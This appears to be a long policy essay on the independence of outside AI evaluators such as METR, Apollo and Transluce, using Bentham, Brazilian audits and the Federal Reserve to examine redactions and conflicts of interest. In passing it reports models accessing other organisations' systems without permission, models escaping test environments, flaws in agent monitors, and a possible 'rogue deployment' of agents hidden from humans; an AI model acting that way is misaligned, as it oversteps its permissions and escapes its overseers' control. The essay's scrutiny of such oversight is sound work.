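Other evaluators have something to sell. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers need the same access as employees, because testing a finished model is too late to catch dangers that arise while the developer is still building and using it. The argument is strong, but Apollo has also been preparing to become such an evaluator, and its website advertises its own product, Watcher. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Axios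 that many existing evaluations leave out important things, such as how often a model introduces security flaws into software. Potential clients should check this claim, since Booz Allen would benefit if they believed it.

### What the White House Accord promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new official name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board should receive reports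 from all of them and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

Under the pledge on outside evaluators, an evaluator can truthfully report that a company's controls work as designed even if the design is too weak for the danger. The evaluator's findings go to a committee of the company's own directors, who owe duties to its shareholders.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start". The accord leaves room for later laws, and a harsh report would strengthen the case for them, so companies have a reason to prefer a gentle evaluator. But an evaluator that nobody believes would not help them avoid legislation. Companies that think ahead should want one that has a reputation for independence and finds few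 serious problems.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and said these met its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible and approves of the four, but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised more in September, when he said evaluators would have the same access as employees. OpenAI chose the assessors and agreed with them on what they would examine. The accord has no penalties, so a company that falls short of a promise risks only some loss of public trust if somebody notices.

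The accord also gives evaluators something new to compete for. Curi had already described organisations competing to become the outside evaluators that companies and the White House accept. Curi also reported complaints from some officials and executives that the existing safety groups were too close to the leading developers. An organisation that wants to be chosen has to impress the public without alarming the companies that choose evaluators.

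### Reasons to overstate danger

Evaluators can also gain by making AI look more dangerous than it is. METR describes its purpose as helping the world "avoid catastrophic mistakes", and many people who give to it presumably fear such mistakes. Finding that the danger was small and shrinking would weaken METR's case for another $71 million and lower its staff's standing. The heads of METR and Apollo have testified to the US Senate about AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, and senators would have less reason to invite them if such behaviour stopped mattering.

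Evaluators have room to exaggerate because much of their work is judgment. METR concluded in its 2026 risk assessment that AI agents inside the companies "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. One evaluator might call something plausible at a probability of 5% and another only at 40%. Neither would be lying, and readers cannot tell from the word alone which threshold the evaluator used.

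An evaluator can face pressure both to go easy and to exaggerate, because the two pressures affect different statements. It needs a particular company's permission for continued access, which discourages it from criticizing that company. Its donations and reputation depend more on whether people think AI in general is dangerous. An evaluator that gave in to both pressures would publish alarming claims about AI in general and mild ones about each developer.

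Companies could readily accept warnings that their models are dangerously capable, because such warnings also say that the models are capable. Curi notes that parts of today's evaluation system grew out of efforts to market new models. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" alongside its hopes for a $2 trillion valuation.

METR has published specific criticisms of companies whose cooperation it needs, which doesn't fit this pattern neatly. In March 2026 it reported several new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and in October it reported vulnerabilities in OpenAI's. An evaluator concerned only with access would have avoided these criticisms, though METR may still have used softer wording elsewhere.

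A danger can be real even when the people reporting it benefit from finding it. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The companies had good reason to keep these incidents quiet, so their admissions are more persuasive than the same claims from someone who raises money by warning about such incidents.

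R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, describes another way sincere alarm can serve private interests. It applies the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists, in which Baptists campaign against legal alcohol sales on moral grounds and bootleggers support the ban because it brings them customers. In R Street's version, AI safety advocates are the Baptists, and companies that want rules to keep out competitors can support their campaign. The advocates need not know about the companies' motive or benefit from the rules.

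### Has the industry already captured AI policy?

According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Metcalf argued in *AI & Society* in 2025 that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture because powerful established companies can exploit safety rules for economic or political advantage. If the law required a $20 million test for every model, a company that spends $1 billion on training could easily pay for it, while a start-up with $30 million in the bank might have to close. Anyone who opposed the test would seem to oppose safety, and few people outside the industry could say whether a cheaper test would be enough.

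*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, conducted in January and February 2024. None of the experts then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought the idea made little sense when training a model already cost a billion dollars. This is a good objection if a rule applies only to the largest models, which few start-ups could build anyway, but not if small companies' cheaper models have to pass the same test.

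Wei and colleagues identified 15 ways in which companies influence policy. Interviewees most often mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider. It came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, while direct lobbying and similar advocacy came up in 13. Even so, most interviewees did not think the industry had captured American AI policy. They also named 14 different goals for regulation. This makes capture hard to prove by Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires an accuser to first say what the public interest is.

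The interviews are now mainly useful as history. When they took place, no American, British or EU authority was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI, and no interviewee suggested that companies were trying to shape the structure of the bodies that would govern them. The accord has since given companies a large part in shaping that structure. The six signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These standards could be weak, suit large companies, or both.

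Birhane and colleagues tried to measure capture more systematically. Seven researchers met weekly for ten months and drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate influence, including lobbying, the revolving door, bribery and exaggerated claims about technology. They found 249 instances of these patterns in 100 news articles, and 89 of the articles contained at least one.

The team drew 25 of the 100 articles at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Researchers who study capture tend to share articles about it, so the Reuters figures are a better guide to ordinary news coverage. They are weak evidence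 of how often lobbying happens, because Reuters doesn't report most lobbying.

The patterns were also hard to apply. Two team members read each article separately. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement until they agreed or dropped the label. Discussion can correct simple mistakes, but with so little initial agreement, another team might have reached a quite different total.

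Several of the patterns also fall well short of capture. A company can break copyright law or complain in public about unfair rules without changing what a regulator does. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not measure the extent of capture or show that any pattern affected a regulation, so their advice that policymakers treat capture as an emergency needs evidence from other sources.

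They identified ten high-profile revolving-door cases, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of them, officials still had a stake in a company while they held public office. Bentham's rule of separation would have excluded those officials or made them sell their stakes, without requiring proof that the stakes had influenced anything.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed regulations and requests for information about AI from American federal agencies. Businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and more law. These comments therefore showed less sign of capture than Wagner's theory of information capture would predict, since it suggests that companies swamp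 agencies with technical material.

Citation counts don't show whose comments the agencies followed, and a company that meets with agencies privately may not need to cite many sources in its comments. Tran and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to public comments. Their result still shows that an open procedure can give a regulator evidence that the industry did not supply. Private evaluators have no such procedure for comments on their drafts, and this research largely omits them. Wei and colleagues list the capture of auditors and other private overseers as a possibility, but neither they nor Birhane and colleagues compared what an evaluator found inside a company with what the evaluator later told the public.

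## Does publishing an evaluator's findings keep it honest?

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 lets readers make part of the missing comparison between what an evaluator found inside a company and what it told the public. METR published its conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bentham would have asked to see the evidence METR could not discuss, because he wanted the public to know the grounds for a decision as well as the decision, with few exceptions.

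### The case for publicity

In *Political Tactics*, which he drafted around 1789 as advice for the French Estates-General, Bentham argued that people in power face many temptations, and that the most constant pressure against these is the knowledge that the public is watching. This pressure works in advance, because a legislator who expects the newspapers to print a speech has to think about how it will look before giving it. An assembly that decides after each debate whether to publish it loses much of this benefit, because members can hope to keep an embarrassing debate secret.

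Bentham also thought that openness helps honest officials, because "suspicion always attaches to mystery" and secrecy makes even their good decisions look bad. He added that voters need to know what their representatives have done before deciding whether to keep them, and that members of the public know things the assembly does not and can correct its mistakes if they can follow its reasoning. Such public scrutiny matters for AI evaluators because penalties for concealment do not correct an evaluator who is honest but wrong.

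He said an assembly should publish the text of each motion, the speeches for and against it, the result, the number of votes on each side and the names of the voters. It should also publish the reports and other documents on which it based its decision.

It doesn't matter much that hardly anyone reads the appendix to a technical report on AI, as long as some competent people do and others listen to them. Bentham mocked those who said the public was too ignorant to judge, because they also wanted to keep it ignorant so that it could not judge. He divided the public into a large group that pays little attention to politics, a smaller one that borrows its opinions, and a few people who examine the evidence for themselves. All of them will form opinions if they care at all. Publishing the evidence helps the few judge better, so the people who borrow their opinions get better ones.

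*Securities against Misrule*, which Bentham wrote in 1822 and 1823, applies the argument to a ruler whom no court could try. It was a plan for Tripoli, in North Africa, which never adopted it. Bentham worked on it with Hassuna D'Ghies, an envoy from Tripoli. He wanted the ruler, the Pasha, to promise not to commit abuses such as secret imprisonment, and to let people report any that occurred. The public opinion tribunal could not fine or jail the Pasha, but a ruler needs many people to obey and cooperate, and they may become less willing if they all learn of an abuse.

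Bentham's *Constitutional Code* compares the Public Opinion Tribunal, his name for the public acting as a judge, to an ordinary court. Its members supply evidence, reach a judgment, and enforce it by giving or withholding their goodwill. They can also suggest improvements. An AI evaluator that misjudges a model usually breaks no law, so the main penalty is a loss of reputation. If nobody outside the company can see the evidence, the public may ruin a careful evaluator's reputation or admire a careless evaluator.

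### What Bentham would have kept secret

Bentham's *Political Tactics* allows an assembly to suspend publicity when it would help an enemy, hurt innocent people unnecessarily, or punish guilty people too severely. For example, a legislature at war should not publish the route of a supply convoy, and an inquiry into a hospital need not print the names of its patients. Bentham did not want an absolute rule, because nobody can foresee every emergency, but he also did not want secrecy to become a normal way of governing. The word "suspend" implies that publicity will return when the danger has passed.

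He also favoured secret ballots in elections. A landlord who could see how a tenant voted could evict the tenant for it, so an open vote would expose the tenant to pressure from the landlord and do little to make the vote serve the public. The same reasoning applies to an evaluator's junior staff if the developer can see who wrote the harshest criticism and might later hire them.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

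On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. As usual, METR accepted free tokens but no payment.

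METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3. It also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of this index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

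In the redaction summary of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explained that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. METR added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

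Even so, the public learned something that Anthropic had not told it. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97, and it thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

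METR also published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In it, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An evaluator trying only to please its host would have had little reason to publish this, and Anthropic allowed it to be published.

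### Who can stop or cut a report

METR had worked under tighter terms on a review it published two weeks earlier. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing. METR made some small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, but did not change its conclusions.

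This is reassuring about that review, but less so about reviews in general, because readers never see the ones a company has vetoed. Suppose a developer commissions ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and vetoes the critical ones. The public then sees only the favourable ones, each honest and each truthfully stating that the developer made no redactions. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many reviews the developer commissioned.

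In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR's new team publishes. It can still require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have more limited rights to publish. The French technology site Clubic claimed in a headline that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, also reports that Anthropic cannot block what they publish.

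For the November assessment, which had begun two months before that announcement, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. This covers almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

OpenAI's terms are similar. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI said that its four outside assessors would publish independently, but it can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay is reasonable when an assessor has found a security flaw that takes time to fix. It does more harm when the finding concerns a model about to be released, because a warning that arrives a month after the release can no longer affect the decision.

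In its pilot, OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work, a useful provision that *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls "meta-transparency". Within three weeks, Apollo was publicly criticising those limits. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, accused OpenAI of interpreting the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, outsiders might never have heard about the disagreement.

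### Are the developers' reasons good ones?

In its October announcement, Anthropic said it withheld some material because it could help malicious actors and some because it was commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It told METR that the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Bentham's exception for information that would help an enemy clearly extends to information that would help malicious actors. If a report explains how to get past the safeguards that stop a model from helping to make a biological weapon, publishing the method could lead to deaths.

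Commercial sensitivity alone does not fit any of his exceptions very well. If a rival learns how to train models more cheaply, Anthropic loses, but its customers may gain from the competition. Keeping the method secret is therefore one of Anthropic's particular interests. The secret can still be legitimate, because companies may keep trade secrets and a developer that expected its evaluators to publish them would stop letting evaluators in. But this secrecy does not protect the public, which accepts it so that evaluators can get access.

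Redactions meant to avoid accelerating other developers are harder to classify. Amodei has called on AI companies to slow down, and if faster development is dangerous, publishing instructions for it would harm everyone. But these redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Outsiders cannot tell which motive decided any particular case, and Anthropic's own staff may not be able to either.

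One way to tell the motives apart is to ask whether the company would show the material to someone who cannot use it to build AI. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November asking for the full report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), saying the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

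Byrne replied the same day in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify refusing to share it with a committee in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's answer will be more informative than its first refusal, when the company may have assumed that anything it sent would become public. If it also refuses a committee that offers confidentiality, fear of helping competitors becomes a weaker explanation, though fear of leaks by Members of Parliament would remain.

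Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued for something close to Bentham's rule in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which she wrote in a personal capacity six weeks before the assessment came out. She wanted evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly because companies learn about each other's safety practices mainly from what they publish, since competitors face legal and social obstacles to exchanging detailed information in private.

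Anthropic's stated reason for redacting is also that competitors would learn from the evidence. The two positions are compatible when a company can separate safety methods from methods for building stronger models. Every developer should copy a better way to monitor AI agents, so a company that redacts one needs a special reason, such as a flaw that agents could exploit. But evidence about how AI speeds up research probably also shows how to speed it up, so deciding whether to publish it is a dilemma.

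### What can readers check?

The answer differs for METR's two main conclusions. Readers can check the estimate that the pace of progress has doubled against the benchmark index. The published figures support the view that Anthropic has sped up, but they don't establish a doubling, because the alternative analyses range from hardly any acceleration to almost three times the earlier rate. Sceptics can therefore give reasons for doubting the estimate, and outside experts can argue about whether the 1.9 or the 1.4 figure is the better guide.

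*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This may be the more important of METR's two conclusions, since a single doubling is much less alarming than one that leads to another. Yet Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. An outsider who thinks METR overlooked one, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, cannot tell whether or how METR considered it.

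Even Bentham's few careful readers then have to take their opinion from METR, like everybody else. This is more worrying because METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. A second opinion would be valuable on evidence this ambiguous, but only Anthropic and METR have seen it.

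Mowshowitz reads METR, reasonably, as implying that its full case is stronger than the one it could make in public. Readers should be slow to accept such a claim from any evaluator. If the public evidence is moderate and the secret evidence is strong, the evaluator is asking for trust on the evidence that matters most. METR's good record of criticising companies it depends on gives readers a reason to trust it, but a new evaluator would have no such record. Cotra makes the same point about her own profession, arguing that if evaluators reported only a high-level judgment after investigating a company, it would be very hard to tell whether they had investigated well, and easier for companies to hire overly friendly evaluators.

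Redactions can make concealment more profitable by lowering q, the chance of discovery, in the condition for honest reporting, R + qF ≥ kG. In the earlier example, an evaluator with a 50% chance of losing $2 million for concealing a problem faced an expected penalty of $1 million. If redactions cut the chance of discovery to 10%, the expected penalty falls to $200,000. With a $40,000 reward for honesty, a job or contract worth more than $240,000 would then make concealment profitable. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general because the company that would gain from the evaluator's silence holds the right to redact.

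Most people will see less than the published report. AP (2026) summarised the assessment as finding that Anthropic is developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", leaving out the restriction to well-specified tasks and the range from 1.3 to 3. Specialists can correct the impression a news summary gives if the evidence is public, but no specialist outside the two organisations can do this for the redacted parts.

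### Is it enough to say that a redaction mattered?

METR's table and notices are meant to make up for some of this. They work best when a redaction doesn't matter. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted otherwise. A reader who trusts METR's honesty can then treat the report as almost complete without also trusting METR's judgment on the disputed questions.

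Readers of the November assessment learned from a similar notice that they were missing more than half of the most informative evidence. This let them rely on the assessment less, which was better than not knowing, but it did not help them make decisions that depended on the missing evidence.

Economic theory suggests that a notice that a company has removed important evidence would put pressure on the company to remove less. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom showed that when a seller can prove facts about a product, sceptical buyers should treat silence as bad news. A seller with a fairly good product then has to disclose the facts, or buyers will assume that it is bad. By the same logic, readers who see the notice should assume the worst about the missing evidence.

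This pressure is weak if the company has another plausible reason for silence. A used-car dealer who won't show the service history is probably hiding a problem with the car. But a developer that won't show its training data might be hiding a danger or a trade secret, so readers can't treat its silence as proof of either. They also can't be sure which way the missing evidence would change their views. Evidence of very fast progress could frighten legislators and attract investors, so Anthropic might have reasons both to hide it and to show it.

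Someone independent therefore needs to check the reasons for secrecy, as judges do under the US Freedom of Information Act. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a federal appeals court required agencies that withhold documents under the Act to list them and justify each omission. A judge can then read the documents in private and order their release. METR's table resembles this list. METR can report that a redaction was important, but if it also thinks the redaction was unnecessary, it can't appeal to a judge or anyone else who could overrule Anthropic.

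METR has not always examined the reasons for secrecy. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal survey of how staff used models. METR said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

### What happened to Brazilian mayors

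Better evidence on publicity comes from outside AI. In 2003, Brazil's federal government began auditing how municipalities spent federal money, choosing them by public lottery and publishing the findings. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), used the lottery to test whether the findings affected how people voted. They studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could stand for re-election in October 2004. The government had audited and reported on 205 of them before the election and audited the other 168 afterwards. Because the lottery determined the timing, the two groups should have been similar, except that voters in the first group could see the findings before they voted.

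Where auditors found two corrupt violations, releasing the report before the election reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, or 17%, and by about 11 points in places with a local radio station. Publicity helped mayors with clean audits, raising their chance of re-election by about 17 points in places with local radio. These results support Bentham's claim that honest officials have something to gain from openness. They also show how much the effect of publicity depends on someone reporting the findings.

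Voters' reactions do not prove that mayors became more honest. A later study by Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), found that corruption was about 8% lower in municipalities that the government had audited before. They attributed most of this reduction to fear of legal punishment and relatively little to fear of voters. This is consistent with Bentham's view that publicity should be combined with trials and dismissals.

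The conditions in Brazil were much more favourable than those AI evaluators work under. A lottery chose which mayors to audit, whereas AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators. The mayors could not redact the findings. Voters could easily understand a finding of theft and act on it at a scheduled election. Publishing an AI evaluation may still put pressure on developers through customers and legislators. But these studies measured how publicity affected the people being audited. They provide little evidence about its effect on the auditors, who were federal employees and had no need to please a mayor.

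### What happened at the Federal Reserve

The best evidence about how publicity affects overseers comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Its members knew that staff taped their meetings to help write the minutes, but most believed that nobody kept a full record. In October 1993, they learned that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts for years. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

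*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), by Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, compares what members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee said before and after they knew that the public would read it. The study used transcripts of 149 meetings between 1987 and 2006, when Alan Greenspan was chairman, and a computer model that sorted the words into 40 topics. A simple before-and-after comparison could have picked up the effects of other changes, such as those in the economy, so the study tested whether newer members changed more than experienced ones. Newer members have more of their careers ahead of them and so more reason to care how outsiders see them.

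Publicity made the newer members prepare better but take fewer risks in the discussion. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, they covered more topics and cited more figures. But when it moved on to what to do about interest rates, they spoke less often, asked fewer questions, kept to fewer topics and talked more like Greenspan.

Hansen and colleagues also measured members' influence by checking whether others later took up the topics they had raised. By this measure, newer members became more influential after 1993, which suggests that the better preparation outweighed the greater caution. However, members can take up bad ideas as easily as good ones, and the study does not show that the committee set better interest rates.

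These findings matter for evaluators because discovering a new danger often depends on a junior person asking an awkward question. If evaluators knew the company would eventually read a transcript of their internal discussions, some might keep quiet about a suspicion they could not yet support. The benefit of publicity came in the work members prepared before the meeting, and written reasons can capture that work without a record of every remark.

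### What should an overseer publish?

Boards and committees with power over a release, such as the safety committee at the OpenAI Foundation, should publish their votes with names attached, so that members cannot blame one another for a bad decision. An evaluator's staff can advise but not decide, and a developer might remember who was hardest on it, so the evaluator need only publish how many of them agreed with the main conclusion. Brinsa reports that "most" of the METR staff who worked on the November assessment supported its headline estimate, but "most" could mean four out of six or nineteen out of twenty, which a reader should treat very differently.

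An evaluator's published reasons should include which evidence influenced its conclusion and what would have changed it. If a company comments on a draft, the evaluator should list the changes it made in response, as METR did in general terms in October. Evaluators should not publish recordings of their private discussions, given what happened at the Federal Reserve.

Evaluators should publish dissents separately, even if the dissenter stays anonymous. METR judged it plausible in its review that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' assessment, Cotra went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research. Readers learned of her view because she has her own blog. An evaluator with less outspoken staff could easily publish a compromise that readers mistake for agreement.

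Evaluators and developers should publish their contract terms on scope, payment, redaction, delay and termination, and the personal interests of the people doing the work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November, does part of this by describing what Transluce plans to assess, what it expects to publish, and the conditions its staff will work under. If OpenAI and Apollo had published the clause on the scope of their pilot, readers could have compared it with Meinke's complaint and OpenAI's denial.

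The public also needs a numbered list of redactions, with a reason for each and the evaluator's opinion of how much each one matters. If even a description would reveal the secret, the list can still record that something is missing. A person whom neither side can dismiss should be able to read the full text and reject bad reasons. Each redaction should have an expiry date, because commercial secrets in AI go out of date quickly. The Federal Reserve's five-year delay would be far too long for a field in which METR thinks one company may have made two years' progress in one. After twelve months, a developer could apply for an extension by explaining what harm publication would do.

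## Can rules on conflicts of interest remove the conflict?

Publishing evaluators' personal interests lets readers take them into account, but the evaluators still have them. Bentham's separation of interest from duty aims to remove the conflict itself. Governments and professions now try to do this with a few standard rules, but each leaves part of the conflict in place.

| Rule | What it removes | What it leaves |
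|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Readers' ignorance of the interest | The interest itself |
| Recusal | The member's part in the decision | The member's influence on colleagues |
| Sale of shares | The gain from a higher share price | Hope of a job, friendships, relatives' shares |
| Ban on gifts | Meals, travel and favours to individuals | Benefits to the whole organisation, such as free tokens |
| Waiting period before an industry job | A quick reward for leniency | A job that the company will hold open |

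A civil servant can sell shares in a listed company in minutes, but people who leave a private AI company often can't sell theirs until the company arranges a sale or lists on a stock exchange. A blind trust, whose manager trades without telling the owner, doesn't help, because the owner knows the manager can't sell the shares either. Until the owner can sell, the only safe course is for them to recuse themselves from judging that company.

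Gift bans may matter more than the size of the gifts suggests. In *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (2016), Colette DeJong and colleagues found that American doctors who had accepted a single meal from a drug company, worth less than $20 on average, prescribed more of the drug the company was promoting. The meals may not have caused this, since companies may prefer to buy meals for doctors who already like the drug.

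### What the evaluators' own standard requires

The main attempt to write such rules for AI evaluators is AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio, which studies biological risks, helped write the standard, so they were writing rules for their own employers. They probably know better than anyone how a developer can interfere with an evaluation, but they also have a reason to avoid rules that their employers would find hard to meet.

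AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises its conditions as access, resources, analytic autonomy and methodological transparency. An evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally examine its internal workings. It needs enough computing power and time to explore what it finds, and it must control the evaluation's scope, its methods and how the results are presented. These conditions matter for independence because a developer can influence a report without giving anyone a benefit, for example by allowing only two days for testing, in which an honest evaluator may find nothing.

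Other clauses deal with the evaluator's own interests:

- Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation".
- Section 2.4(3) covers shares that other companies hold in the evaluator, including the developer's competitors.
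- Section 2.4(5) covers staff who work on the evaluation and also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

Only section 2.2 separates interest from duty in Bentham's sense. Section 2.4 relies on publicity, so an evaluator can keep a conflict and still comply by telling readers about it.

Members of the AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in September 2026. The Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, called on developers to use evaluators that "disclose and mitigate" their conflicts. Under the letter's conditions, frontier companies should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment or other reward should depend on the findings. The letter is not binding, but its signatories want such conditions codified and enforced.

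Some members' own rules also go beyond disclosure. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), staff with a financial interest recuse themselves, and nobody's pay depends on the results of an evaluation.

### An evaluator in talks about a job

While METR was assessing Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, one of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this in its report, but answered "No" to the AEF-1 checklist question about staff who also work for the developer or a competitor.

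That answer was accurate, because an applicant is not yet an employee. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the question is at fault because it leaves out job offers, recent employment and past consulting. Between Bak-Coleman's first essay on the Forum and this one, people involved in the project had pointed to AEF-1 as evidence that they took independence seriously.

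Bak-Coleman is right about the gap in the checklist, but the general duty in section 2.4 does not share it. Talks about a job are plainly a potential conflict relevant to the evaluation, and METR disclosed them. The weakness of a general duty is that each evaluator decides what is relevant. For example, the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. According to Bak-Coleman, his recent employment at OpenAI does not appear in that report's checklist.

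A specific question would settle such cases. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. A 48-month period ending in December 2026 would begin just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it would cover most of the industry's recent growth. Evaluators who answered "yes" would only have to add a sentence to the report.

METR also has a conflict policy, under which it promises to mitigate conflicts where possible and disclose the rest. In a test that Bak-Coleman quotes from the policy, METR writes down the full details of any conflict and what the person contributed to the assessment. It then asks whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" who read all this would have "materially less trust" in the result.

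METR's rule resembles the one for American auditors, who lose their independence if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt their impartiality. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, can overrule an auditor who applies that test too leniently, whereas METR judges for itself what a reasonable outsider would think. People confident of their own honesty tend to assume a reasonable outsider would agree. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under auditors' rules, mainly because of its staff's close personal ties to Anthropic.

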